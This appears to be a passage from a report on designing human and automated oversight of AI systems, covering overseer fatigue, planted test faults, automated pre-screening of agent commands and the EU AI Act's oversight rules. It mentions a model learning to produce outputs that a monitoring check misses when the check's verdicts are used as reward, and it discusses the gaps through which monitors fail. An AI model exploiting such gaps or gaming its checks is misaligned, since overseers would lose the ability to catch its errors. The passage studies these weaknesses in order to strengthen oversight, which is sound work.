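If fatigue is the problem, the same people can keep both roles but work in shorter stretches, as safety drivers do under two-hour limits. Annotators for *PADMÉ* could take breaks or withdraw without penalty, and they rated their confidence in each choice, using the lowest score for guesses. If an annotator guessed more often late in a shift, a company could end the shift and have someone else check the last hour's labels.

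Planted test items measure the decline more directly. The company secretly inserts faults and counts how many the overseer catches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a similar combination of calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose standards drift. Planted faults might also keep people alert by making faults less rare.

Measuring one person this way takes many planted items. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands caught fell from 17% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like that in one person, a company would need about 105 planted items early in sessions and another 105 late. At one planted item for every 50 prompts, that person would have to go through 10,500 prompts. A team of 20 could get through them quickly, but the result would only describe the team as a whole.

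Expert review is no easier, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a company that hires experts to check its raters then has to find a way to assess the experts.

Breaks take relatively little time. A fifteen-minute break after every two hours of work reduces working time by about 11%, and two people in a car can swap jobs with only a short stop. Planted items take a little more time, because people have to do work that has no other use. In a moving car, a fake hazard could cause a real accident, so a company would have to use a simulator or a closed track.

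None of this helps with mistakes people make even when rested. Planted items have the same limitation, because they contain only faults that somebody thought to plant. It is also unclear how much the trained model would gain, because the studies of annotator fatigue described earlier did not compare models trained on ratings from early in a shift with models trained on ratings from late in a shift.

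### Automated first checks

Software can check every action or label first and send only the doubtful ones to a person. In the earlier example with 10,000 permission prompts, 100 were for dangerous commands. An automated check that catches 89% of them, as Claude Code's did, would flag 89. If it also flagged 1% of the 9,900 harmless commands (an invented rate), a person would have 188 prompts to read instead of 10,000, and almost half would be dangerous. People would probably pay more attention to the shorter list, but they would never see the 11 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

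The developer therefore needs to send people a random sample of what the software allowed. For some of the flagged items, the developer should also hide the software's decision until the person has made their own, since people tend to adopt a suggestion they have seen.

Using software as a separate reviewer does not guarantee an independent review. The Blocker in the video-game experiment learned its overseers' mistakes because it was trained on their decisions. An automated check may also agree with some people more than others. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of people and an AI system compared the same 209 pairs of answers. The AI agreed with specially trained internal raters 64% of the time and with raters from the general public 44% of the time. This was an older system, and neither figure measures accuracy. But a company that chose an automated check because it agreed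 with the company's own experts could end up with one that misses the same errors they do.

Running the check uses computing time, and false alarms interrupt people's work. If the developer also uses the check's verdicts as a reward, the model can learn to produce whatever the check misses. The developer should therefore keep the verdicts of a check that guards the system out of the reward, for the same reason that it keeps out the judgments of held-out overseers.

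### When nobody else can do the job

A programmer who works alone has no colleague to label their approvals, and a small clinic may have only one specialist. GAO accepts that an agency with too few staff cannot always separate duties, but requires it to design other controls.

For AI, Baum and Laux suggest putting the independent person at another level of the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework they both contributed to, gives the example of software that assesses job applicants. A hiring manager decides whether to rely on it for each applicant, a technician monitors its overall performance, and compliance officers look into possible unfairness. The hiring manager may still have two roles, but the technician can notice if the manager has accepted 99% of the software's recommendations.

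Baum and Laux also recommend showing the person where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They acknowledge that neither measure removes the conflict, and they did not test either one. The technician's data may also come from the hiring manager's decisions. The technician would then see high agreement and could mistake it for accuracy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

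Awareness is a modest requirement, since a radiologist can know about automation bias and still adopt a wrong suggestion. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate verification is important because a second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

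*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input. The Act calls this a feedback loop. A hospital model that retrains on diagnoses it has suggested fits this description closely. A driving model that learns from a tired driver's late takeovers fits less well, because the error begins with the driver rather than the system's output. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, which include Article 15.

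Neither article forbids an overseer from also supplying training data, or requires someone who supplied none of it to test the result. A company could therefore comply even if the same clinicians corrected the model, provided its labels and judged the next version, as long as it addressed the feedback loop in some other way.

The requirements do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

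- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the requirements take effect will generally be subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a model is retrained every few weeks, a regulator may have to decide when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change.
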